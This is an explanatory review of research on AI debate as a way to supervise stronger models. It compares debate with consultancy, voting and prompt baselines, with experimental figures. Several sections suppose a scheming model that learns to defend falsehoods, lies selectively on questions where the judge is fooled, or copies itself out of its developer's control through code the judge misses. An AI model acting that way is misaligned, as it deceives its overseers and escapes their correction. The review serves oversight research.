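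Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it helps mainstream judges most, because they measure its benefit against the consultant, which gives 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. Those figures differ mainly because the consultant made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The paper's test of whether debate's advantage depended on prior beliefs was not significant (p = 0.13).

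The small overall decline with consultancy conceals two large effects that almost cancel out:

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| False | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Consultants defending the correct answer helped a great deal, but the harm from those defending a wrong answer was slightly larger. In all, consultants corrected 79 wrong answers and turned 85 right ones wrong. The coin flip also assigned a few more wrong answers than correct ones. Weighting the two rows equally would give 60.7% instead of 60.0%.

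Excluding the head start, debate's advantage is the difference between a gain of 31 correct verdicts and a loss of 6. This is 8.3 points, or about 2.2 standard errors if the sessions are treated as independent. But each participant judged several claims, so the sessions weren't independent and the true margin of error is wider. The advantage probably exists, but its size is quite uncertain.

### The case for being wrong half the time

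A real assistant is usually right much more than half the time, at least on questions that today's researchers can check. Michael and colleagues nevertheless picked the consultant's side by coin flip, partly to give consultancy and debate the same starting point. In a debate, exactly one of the two sides is right, and the judge learns nothing from the fact that someone is defending an answer. If a consultant chose its own answer and was right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by always agreeing, which would beat most debate results without any supervision. When a coin picks the side, always agreeing scores 50%.

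The other reason is that, as Michael and colleagues describe it, assigned consultancy is a worst-case version of RLHF, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

The persuasion formula supports this second argument. If developers rewarded a model for convincing the judge, its extra reward for defending the truth would be the difference between how often right and wrong consultants win. Accuracy of 74% means that right consultants win 48 percentage points more often than wrong ones. In debate, 84% accuracy means that a debater wins 84% of the time with the right answer and 16% with the wrong one, a difference of 68 points. On this view, accuracy correctly drops to 50% with a perfectly persuasive consultant, because rewarding such a model for convincing the judge would give it no incentive to be honest.

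Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, want researchers to measure this incentive directly. Their measure is the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities: the one the judge assigns to the model's answer when the model defends the truth, and the one the judge assigns when it defends a falsehood. They argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for consultancy and that earlier comparisons with debate were therefore incorrect. That seems too strong, because if we count wins and losses instead of probabilities, and a coin flip decides which side the model defends, accuracy and the incentive always rank protocols in the same order.

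Their other objection is harder to answer. They say that a win for debate over assigned consultancy only confirms the expected result that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. In their own small experiment, with 100 school maths problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, consultancy created a weaker incentive for honesty than the judge's unaided opinion did. It also did worse than a single argument with no questions allowed, which suggests that talking to the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate. By contrast, Khan and colleagues found that additional rounds of questions improved accuracy in longer conversations about hidden stories.

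Kenton and colleagues use assigned consultancy for the same reason as Michael and colleagues, though they consider it a weak baseline. It was weak on their questions with images, where judges were significantly less accurate with a consultant than with no help. Debate could therefore beat consultancy without being significantly better than the judge alone.

These positions are compatible. Assigned consultancy is a reasonable baseline for testing whether an opponent makes lying less likely to succeed, but it gives a poor estimate of how well people would do with one ordinary assistant.

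Assigning the consultant an answer at random is an imperfect test of the worst case, because the models that play the consultant have usually been trained to be honest and may not argue their best for a falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. Assigned consultants are wrong more often than real assistants, but when they are wrong they may be less convincing than a model that sincerely believes the wrong answer.

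## An adviser who chooses the answer

An ordinary assistant decides for itself which answer to recommend. *Open consultancy* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, uses such an adviser as a control condition and argues that researchers should use this condition in place of assigned consultancy. Anyone developing a debate protocol should also check that the protocol beats open consultancy, which is simpler.

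### How open consultancy works

Roger assumes a trusted judge who lacks expertise, and an expert model that may be scheming, meaning that it may be trying to subvert the people who oversee it. Training repeats three steps:

1. The model picks one of two answers.
2. It writes a case for that answer.
3. The judge reads the case and estimates the probability that the answer is right. That probability is the model's reward.

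In assigned consultancy, a coin toss decides which answer the model argues for. After training, assigned consultancy uses the judge's verdict as the final answer, while Roger's open consultancy uses the model's own choice and no longer involves the judge.

Roger argues that if the truth is easier to defend, even an untrusted model trained to be convincing will learn to choose it, whatever its aims. Suppose that on some question the judge gives the right answer a 70% chance after reading the best case for it, and the wrong answer a 60% chance after reading the best case for that. In open consultancy, a model that maximizes reward will always pick the right answer. In assigned consultancy, the judge thinks the adviser is probably right in both cases, so agrees both times and is correct half the time. To do better, the judge would have to know that 60% is low for a true answer, whereas open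 consultancy only requires the judge to give the right answer a higher chance than the wrong one.

If the cases for the right and wrong answers are equally convincing, a scheming model can choose the wrong answer every time without being any less convincing, whereas a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. But because of this exception, Roger weakened the post's main claim from "always" more effective than assigned consultancy to "usually" more effective.

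Roger also notes that open consultancy is close to ordinary RLHF, which rewards a model for outputs that a reward model, trained to predict human ratings, scores highly. One difference is that the reward model may have memorised many true answers, which it can't do for questions whose answers nobody knows.

Roger still suggests using assigned consultancy to train the judge, on similar questions with known answers. A judge who learned from an open consultant's record might come to trust the consultant completely. Every answer would then earn the full reward, and training could no longer change the consultant.

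### A judge with noisy opinions

Roger goes further and claims that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate. The main argument is a toy model in which the judge's opinions are mostly noise. The convincingness of the case for the truth follows a normal distribution with mean ε and standard deviation σ. For the falsehood, the mean is −ε and the standard deviation is the same, and ε is much smaller than σ. Roger assumes that the noise in the two cases is independent, that the adviser can't predict it, and that reading the cases side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is.

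A debate gives the right answer only if the case for the truth happens to come out ahead. The chance of that is

P(debate is right) = Φ(√2 × ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, debate is right 55.6% of the time. The open consultant expects a higher reward for defending the truth, so it always defends the truth, and its answers are right 100% of the time.

Most of this advantage comes from training, which averages the judge's noise over many questions, whereas a debate verdict is a single noisy judgment. The majority verdict of about 210 independent debates on the same question would be right 95% of the time. Roger also describes a more efficient fix, distilled debate, in which a model learns to predict who would win a debate and its prediction serves as the answer.

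The assumption that the adviser can't predict the noise matters even more. An adviser that could foresee how the judge would react to the case for each answer would pick the answer that was going to score higher. It would then choose the truth 55.6% of the time, the same rate as debate. So the advantage over debate depends entirely on the adviser being unable to predict the judge's quirks, and a more capable adviser will presumably predict them better. Roger expected models of GPT-4's generation to be fairly bad at spotting questions on which a lie would score higher.

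A second toy model illustrates the same point. The judge reads only Spanish, and the expert doesn't know this. The judge is certain after seeing a Spanish quotation that supports the right answer and undecided after anything else. If 1% of texts are in Spanish, debate scores 50.5%. The open consultant again always picks the right answer, because it is the only one the judge ever rates above 50%.

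The third example, which doesn't depend on noise, involves mathematical claims that can be settled only by a long calculation whose result nobody can guess in advance. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to show that calculation, since half the time it would support the opponent. An open consultant can do the calculation before choosing its answer.

### Does the truth need an opponent?

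Akbir Khan, the lead researcher of the persuasiveness experiments in the previous section, objected in the comments that how convincing an argument is depends on the judge and on what else the judge reads. Khan could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one when reading it alone. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them, and most of the benefit comes from that comparison.

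If so, there is no general reason to expect the truth to be more convincing than a falsehood when nobody argues against the consultant. On questions where the falsehood is more convincing, open consultancy is worse than a coin toss because the trained model always picks the falsehood. An open consultant that could predict the judge perfectly would be right on exactly the questions where the truth is easier to defend unopposed, while debate would be right wherever the truth is easier to defend against an opponent. Khan expects debate to be right on considerably more questions when the judge lacks expertise.

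Roger pointed to Khan and colleagues' own data, in which consultants convinced the judge more often when they were right. The difference was small in their main comparison, where 54% accuracy means, by the persuasion formula for assigned consultancy, that right consultants won only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. This average suggests that always telling the truth earns more than always lying, but a model that can tell which questions lies work on could earn still more by lying only on those. Khan's objection therefore seems strongest for very capable advisers. Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate with very smart models, but considered it an open empirical question when and on which tasks this would start to matter.

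Julian Michael, from the team that introduced assigned consultancy, raised a different objection, that a model can choose its answer and still face an opponent. A model trained to win debates should also learn to choose the answer most likely to win, and could then defend it against the next most likely one. Comparing open consultancy with assigned debate changes both who chooses the answer and whether there is an opponent. Michael prefers to compare open consultancy with open debate, which adds an opponent but still lets the model choose.

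Roger accepted this point about training but still disagreed somewhat with Michael about calculating before answering. Michael suggested that a debater could generate many chains of reasoning and use one that supports its side. Roger thought this would often work for the right answer but might work terribly for the wrong one.

Michael also defended the coin toss as a research tool, because two protocols can't differ much when the judge can already score well by deferring. Roger then said that researchers trying to make debate work can learn a lot from assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline", but that those asking how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative they have. Much of the dispute disappears once researchers state which of these aims they have.

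### One adviser, three scores

The choice of control can reverse a result. Take an adviser that picks the right answer on 84% of questions. The judge gives the correct verdict 90% of the time when the adviser is right, but only 20% of the time when the adviser is wrong. If the judge still gives the verdict, open consultancy scores

0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 20% = 78.8%

Assigned consultancy gives the two situations equal weight and scores 55%. A judge who accepted every answer the adviser chose, without reading anything, would score 84%. A debate that scored 70% would be 15 points above assigned consultancy and 8.8 points below open consultancy.

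The assigned score stays the same however reliable the adviser's own choices are, provided the judge's two rates don't change. The other two scores rise with the adviser's reliability:

| Adviser's own choice is right | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy | Always agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| 70% | 55% | 69% | 70% |
| 84% | 55% | 78.8% | 84% |
| 95% | 55% | 86.5% | 95% |

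In the 84% row, the judge's scrutiny lowers accuracy. Out of 100 questions, the judge catches 3.2 of the adviser's 16 mistakes but rejects 8.4 of the adviser's 84 right answers. A judge who rejects right answers at that rate would have to catch more than 52.5% of the mistakes to do better than one who always agrees.

If debate verdicts are 70% accurate whether or not the adviser chose correctly, debate catches 11.2 of the 16 mistakes, 8 more than open consultancy. It also rejects 25.2 right answers, 16.8 more than open consultancy. Its accuracy is therefore lower, since accuracy counts both errors equally, but debate would still be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer did more than 2.1 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

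### What Kenton and colleagues found

Kenton and colleagues tested both open protocols on the nine tasks described earlier. In their open debate, one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer the model would choose for itself, and the other has to defend the opposite answer. The model chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images.

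The open consultancy and open debate results reuse existing transcripts. For open consultancy, the researchers asked the same model each question directly and, from the two assigned-consultancy transcripts for that question, kept the one that defended the model's answer. For open debate, they used the existing debates and labelled the debater defending that answer as the protagonist. Open debate accuracy is therefore almost identical to ordinary debate accuracy by construction. The consultants hadn't chosen the answers they defended, and they were instructed to win, with no particular regard for honesty.

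On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. If a paper reported only these accuracies, readers would conclude that adding an opponent doesn't improve accuracy and sometimes lowers it.

The results were very different when the model chose the wrong answer. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, so their verdicts were very little help in identifying mistakes. In open debate, judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, but much better when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues consider the improvement on wrong answers more important for training, because a judge who approves a model's mistakes rewards them.

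The evidence about mistakes comes from fairly few questions. With 128 questions per task, the error rates imply about 46 wrong choices on the hidden-text tasks, 102 on the text tasks with nothing hidden, and 37 on the image task. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margins of error are about 14, 10 and 16 percentage points, respectively. These samples are large enough to show a large difference but too small to measure it precisely.

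The first version of these results contained a mistake, which came to light when Roger commented on the team's forum post in July 2024. On tasks with nothing hidden, weak judges seemed to score about the same with an open consultant as alone, although they could have scored higher by simply trusting the consultant. Roger thought the judges might be too suspicious. When the researchers checked their code, they found they had picked transcripts using the answer of the weak judge's model instead of the consultant's, so they had been studying consultants who defended what the judge already believed.

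The correction raised weak judges' accuracy with open consultancy above their accuracy with open debate, to roughly the level the consultant model reaches when it answers alone. It raised the protagonist's win rate slightly and left debate accuracy unchanged. The conference version of the paper describes the corrected pattern. The correction also makes open consultancy look more like automatic agreement, since a weak judge can hardly match a strong model's accuracy without accepting most of its answers.

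Kenton and colleagues also compared open and assigned consultancy. Judges did about equally well with both when the consultant was right, but they did worse with open consultancy when the consultant was wrong, probably because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. The 84% example doesn't account for this difference, because I assumed that the judge catches 20% of wrong advice in both conditions.

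If the judge instead caught 30% of the wrong advice on questions the adviser would have answered correctly by itself, assigned consultancy would score about 59% rather than 55%.

None of this tests Roger's central claim, because Kenton and colleagues didn't train the consultants. Roger regards open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, not to catch its honest mistakes. Roger most wanted to see an experiment that trains a consultant to choose its side and be as convincing as possible, then checks whether it starts defending answers it thinks are wrong. A harder version would add a small reward for wrong answers, to check that honesty wasn't just luck. In the original post, Roger gave a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on the hidden-story questions.

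### Measuring the incentive to be honest

A judge who always agrees with the consultant can have high accuracy without supervising anything. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares open consultancy with a debate whose critic may agree with the proposer. In one pairing of Claude models, the judge always agreed with the consultant and scored 60.8%, because the consultant was right that often.

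Elasky and colleagues preferred a measure called macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong proposals and averages the two. The judge who always agreed got 0.378. Michael objected that judges who accept and reject about equally often score higher on this measure, even if they are guessing. If half the proposals are right, a judge who accepts a random half of them gets 0.5, and one who accepts a random 90% gets about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues agreed and recalculated their results with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Any judge who guesses scores zero on average, and so does one who always agrees. In the 84% example, open consultancy scores 0.10 and debate 0.40.

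Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues apply a similar idea to the model's reward. They call their measure, introduced in the previous section, the agent score difference (ASD):

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) and p(false) are the judge's probabilities for each answer after the model has defended it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. They needn't add up to 1, because they come from two separate conversations. In a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever answer the model defends, so the two probabilities do add up to 1 and the ASD depends only on the judge's probability for the true answer.

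ASD doesn't depend on how often today's models choose to be honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so OpenTrust would have excellent accuracy. But its ASD is zero, because the model scores as well by lying as by telling the truth.

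If the percentages in the 84% example were the judge's stated probabilities, the ASD would be log 0.9 − log 0.8, or 0.12, for consultancy and log 0.7 − log 0.3, or 0.85, for debate. So debate in this example would give the model a much stronger reason to be honest, even though it yields lower accuracy than open consultancy.

How much that matters depends on how the model responds to the incentive. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a formula in which the probability of choosing the truth is

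q = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β))

When β is very large, the incentive has no effect and the model chooses at random, as in assigned consultancy. The model always chooses the side with the higher reward when β is close to zero, like Roger's fully trained consultant. In the example, the consultant would choose the truth 53% of the time and the debater 70% if β were 1, but both would always choose it if β were near zero. Roger's case for open consultancy therefore depends on training the model to respond to even a small reward advantage for the truth.

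For the maths experiment described earlier, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had five combinations of models and tools do the arguing. They replaced the logarithms with the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, to avoid infinite values. In the form they give, the resulting measure is twice the difference between the two probabilities, so the maximum is 2.

| Protocol | ASD |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 |
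| One argument, no questions | 1.229 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 |

On the new measure, debate scores roughly four to five times as high as consultancy, but only 11% to 15% higher than the judge alone. For the simultaneous debates, the score corresponds to an average probability of about 85% on the right answer, compared with 81% when the judge had no help. The size of the gain still depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

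Like assigned consultancy, ASD depends on models arguing convincingly for falsehoods when told to, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge. They add that a protocol might work only on questions with known answers.

A protocol can favour honesty on average but still reward lying on some questions. Suppose the ASD is 0.2 on 90 questions and −0.5 on the other 10. The average is 0.13, which looks like an incentive for honesty, but a model that recognised the 10 questions would score highest by lying on them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should also examine a protocol's worst scores, because a single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses could be enough for a very capable model to copy itself out of its developer's control.

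## Giving the control the same help, compute and prompting

Unlike a judge with one consultant, a judge in a debate gets a second speaker, a case for each answer, rebuttals, usually more text, and output from more model calls. When debate does better, any of these could be the reason. Experimenters can find out which by giving the control some of them and measuring how much of the gain remains.

| Condition | What the judge gets | What debate still adds |
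|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | One case, for an answer picked at random | The other case, a direct comparison, rebuttal, often more text |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately | A direct comparison, rebuttal |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together | Rebuttal |
| Debate without rebuttal | Opening speeches only | Rebuttal, more text |

In any comparison in this table, debate may also use more computation than the control, and the judge's instructions may suit one condition better than the other.

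### Ensembled and double consultancy

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) introduced both of the stronger consultancy controls, using questions about stories the judge could not read.

In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and the experimenters average the probabilities. Suppose the judge gives the right answer an 80% chance after reading the case for it, and the wrong answer a 65% chance after reading the case for that. In assigned consultancy, this judge believes both consultants and is right half the time. In ensembled consultancy, the right answer gets the average of 80% and 35%, which is 57.5%, so the verdict is correct. Averaging cancels out a judge's general tendency to trust consultants. That tendency probably explained much of debate's lead in Khan and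 colleagues' main comparison. Double consultancy goes further by showing the judge both cases at once, though neither consultant sees what the other wrote.

Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The ordinary version agreed with consultants 72% of the time, so the researchers fine-tuned it on people's verdicts from earlier debate and consultancy experiments. The speakers were versions of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, so the judge's only disadvantage was not having the story. The researchers first trained the speakers to imitate speeches by people and GPT-4. Then they had each model write two speeches for the same side and trained it towards the one that left the judge more confident in that side. One model learned by debating a copy of itself and another by persuading the judge with no opponent. The second model wrote the speeches for all three kinds of consultancy.

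The table gives accuracy averaged over versions saved at different points in training. The easier questions are the 66% on which the debate model chose to defend the right answer before it had been trained against itself.

| Condition | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
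| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat assigned consultancy by nine points. Four of those points come from hearing a case for each answer and three from reading the cases side by side, which leaves two for the debate itself. Nearly all of that two-point gain comes from the harder questions. Debate led by 3.7 points on those, but there were only about 147 of them, so the lead amounts to five or six questions for each version of the model and could easily be larger or smaller in another sample.

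Rebuttal probably doesn't explain the last two points. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for debates with one speech per side, which leaves no chance for rebuttal, and judges were just as accurate as in the two-speech version. Either the debaters rebutted badly or the judges didn't benefit from their rebuttals. These were small models, and the result might not hold for the human debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

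A single-speech debate looks the same to the judge as double consultancy. The only difference is that the debaters learned by competing for the judge's confidence, while the consultants learned to persuade without competition. At the start of training, judges were equally accurate in both conditions. In the second half of training, every version of the debate model led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultant.

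So debate's remaining advantage seems to come from how the models were trained. One could also describe the single-speech debaters as consultants trained specifically for double consultancy. The full debate with rebuttals had no advantage over that control.

### Five pairs of models on code and logic

In Arnesen's experiment, a consultant still had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap by using open consultancy as the control. Their debates add a critic, another copy of the strong model, which may agree with the proposed solution. The judge sees the whole problem and marks the solution right or wrong. Each problem keeps the same solution in every condition, so any difference between conditions comes from what the judge reads about the solution.

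The code tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic tasks were the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from examples and produce the exact grid of coloured squares.

The measure was macro-F1, mentioned in the previous section. Let *a* be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *r* the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and *e* its total number of mistakes. Then

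F1 for right solutions = 2a / (2a + e)

F1 for wrong solutions = 2r / (2r + e)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts everything is 70% accurate, with F1 scores of 0.82 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge who accepts 52 of the right solutions and rejects 18 of the wrong ones is also 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.66. Elasky and colleagues rejected accuracy because the share of right solutions varied between settings and because consultancy tends to make judges agree more, so accuracy could favour whichever condition pushed the judge towards the commoner verdict. The cost is that a gain of 14 points in macro-F1 does not mean 14 more correct verdicts per hundred.

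| Strong model / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Debate's gain in macro-F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
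| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

These gains are large for tasks in which nothing is hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues had found little benefit on such tasks. The two results near zero could still reflect a small gain, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about three to five points.

With the first Qwen pair, the critic mainly stopped the judge from accepting bad code. Adding the critic's opening to the bare solution cut the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions by 35 points and hardly changed its acceptance of correct ones. The Opus judge was instead too reluctant to accept correct solutions. The critic's opening raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33 points and of wrong ones by 8.5 points.

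### A better prompt for the control

The gain for the first Qwen pair depended heavily on the judge's instructions. The original prompt included four instructions: work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, find a concrete failing input before rejecting a solution, and lean towards accepting when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues read debates in which the judge had wrongly overruled both speakers, and noticed that it tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. They deleted all four instructions and reran the judge on the same transcripts. They also tried a stronger judge, the 122B model itself.

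| | 35B judge, original prompt | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge, original prompt | 122B judge, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| Debate's gain | 14.0 points | 7.3 points | 3.3 points | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Debate's score barely moved in any of these versions, and the gain shrank because consultancy improved. With the 35B judge, deleting a few paragraphs of instructions halved the gain. *When does debate help a weak judge* acknowledges that part of the original gain came from a depressed consultancy score, and treats 7.3 points as the more robust estimate for this pair. The 122B judge was no weaker than the debaters, so we can learn little about weak supervision from its results, but they fit the same pattern of a critic adding less when the judge is better on its own.

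The simpler prompt isn't better for every judge. With gpt-oss-20B, it lowered the consultancy score by 2.4 points and the debate score by 5.5, partly because the judge more often returned verdicts that the program couldn't read. A fair comparison would therefore tune the prompt for each condition with equal effort, on questions outside the test, and compare the best version of debate with the best version of the control. For the 35B judge, the simpler prompt was the better of the two in both conditions, so the 7.3-point difference at least compares the best versions among the prompts tried. Elasky's team did not rerun the two logic pairs with the simpler prompt, so their gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points might also shrink.

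Weak prompts had already produced false gains in research on self-correction, where a model reviews and revises its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran a published experiment that asked a model to write text containing a list of required concepts. With the published prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. But the review prompt gave clearer instructions about the task than the first prompt did. When the researchers put clear instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first answer, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

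### What the second consultant tested

A critic also uses extra computation. Elasky and colleagues argue that the extra computation does not explain their results on code, because doubling the consultants does not close the gap with debate. They report differences of +2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair (p = 0.24) and −5.6 points for the smaller one (p = 0.003).

Those figures are the score with two consultants minus the score with one, not a comparison with debate. For the larger pair, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 with one consultant to 0.717 with two, still well below debate's 0.833 under the original prompt. That implies a lead of roughly 12 points for debate, but the scores cover different sets of verdicts and nobody tested the difference directly. For the smaller pair, debate had not beaten one consultant, so there was no lead for a second consultant to reduce.

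The design also differs from Arnesen's double consultancy. Each of Elasky's consultants writes its own solution and defends it, and the judge gives a separate verdict on each solution. Both consultants may defend the same answer, and neither has any reason to point out a flaw in the other's work. The experiment therefore tests whether more one-sided advice helps, and it mostly didn't. It does not show how debate would compare with two opposing cases about one solution. Elasky's team call the experiment preliminary and did not run it on the logic puzzles. For the larger pair, the change of prompt raised the single-consultant score about four times as much as adding a second consultant did.

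The debates without rebuttal are better evidence that extra text doesn't explain the gain. The judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening in these debates, while in consultancy it saw the solution and two rounds of speeches defending it. With the simpler prompt and the 35B judge, the short debate scored 0.847 and consultancy 0.774. On all three pairs where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict in the short and full versions 94% to 99% of the time. Leaving out the rebuttals would therefore use less compute with little or no loss of accuracy.

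### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic's macro-F1 was clearly higher than that of a judge that saw only the solution. In the gpt-oss pair it was slightly lower than the judge's, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points higher. A more familiar explanation, that models are better at checking solutions than at producing them, doesn't account for why debate helped in only some pairs, because it was true of all five strong models.

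The researchers measured checking by reviewing transcripts with correct verdicts and recording whether the judge had done its own working. In debates, judges in the three successful pairs did so at least 91% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one. For the smaller Qwen pair, the rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

*When does debate help a weak judge* describes a programming problem that asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposed code rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the code. With a critic, which pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case of three nodes and a sum of three, where the minimum is five, the judge confirmed the error with its own working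 and rejected the code.

In the other example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. This gave the gpt-oss judge the information it needed to reach the right verdict. But in its table of checks, the judge wrongly stated that the code had a special rule for zero, and it rejected the objection with high confidence.

Five pairs are too few to establish the condition. Three pairs met both requirements and the other two met neither, so we can't tell from the data whether both are necessary. The three successful pairs also included the most capable models, so general ability could explain their success instead.

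The first requirement is also somewhat circular. When debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so debate's gain was close to the critic's score minus the consultancy score. The proposed predictor is the critic's score minus the judge's score on the bare solution. The consultancy and bare-solution scores are similar, so the gain and the predictor would tend to move together whatever the mechanism. For example, a prompt that lowers the judge's score when it has no critic raises both.

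The critic and judge matched so closely that anyone who copied the critic's verdict on these problems would have done about as well as the judge. This does not count against debate as a source of accurate labels. But the critics were free to say what they believed and had not been trained to win, so the experiment does not test whether a judge who checks claims would catch a critic that was trying to mislead.

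### Debate without a judge, and majority voting

Researchers have tested the compute explanation much more thoroughly in another kind of debate, which has no judge. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and vote. This is meant to improve the models' answers, not to supervise the models. The natural control is a majority vote among the same number of independent answers, which keeps the repeated attempts but removes the discussion.

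In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 with voting, using the full GSM8K test of school maths problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate scored 83.2% after one round, which takes six responses in all, and 83.0% after two rounds, which take nine. Voting scored higher with the same number of responses, at 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. The paper that introduced the debate method had compared it with a vote among three answers, which scored 82.5%, so debate looked slightly better.

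In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave the vote less computation than debate by counting only the answers that five models gave before any discussion. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with the vote.

They also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent has a probability of giving the right answer and treats every answer it reads as one more piece of evidence. If all the agents are right 60% of the time, the answers an agent reads are also right 60% of the time on average, so reading them leaves its expected accuracy at 60%. Accuracy over the rounds is therefore a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present one. Voting does raise accuracy. On a two-choice question, the majority of five independent agents would be right about 68% of the time. The proof's weak point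 is its assumption that agents only count answers. An agent that could recognise a good argument would be more likely to move towards the truth, and the proof would not apply to it.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the strongest recent test in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They used 23 open-weight models and more than 5,500 runs, and paired every debate with a vote among the same number of generated answers. The main comparison was between three agents debating for three rounds and a vote among nine independent answers.

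| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic exam questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate scores four points higher than a single answer but no higher than the vote, and it does significantly worse than the vote on common-sense questions. Even this comparison favors debate, which used 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) because the agents repeatedly reread one another's answers. The models corrected each other more often than they misled each other, but voting did at least as well without any discussion.

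Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, had also found that debate usually did worse than simpler methods, and suggested combining different models. Ferreira and colleagues tried this with 80 teams of three different models. Debate scored 88.4%, and a vote among the same models scored 89.4%. Mixing models did help weaker teams, but voting without debate was enough to get that benefit.

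Their experiment also shows how debate can be handicapped. At first, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points in one large comparison. The transcripts of some long debates had filled the models' context windows, the amount of text they can take in, leaving no room for a final answer, and the scoring program counted the missing answers as wrong. With larger windows, the deficit was 0.06 points. On the hardest questions, the error favored debate because a limit on output length had held back the voting control.

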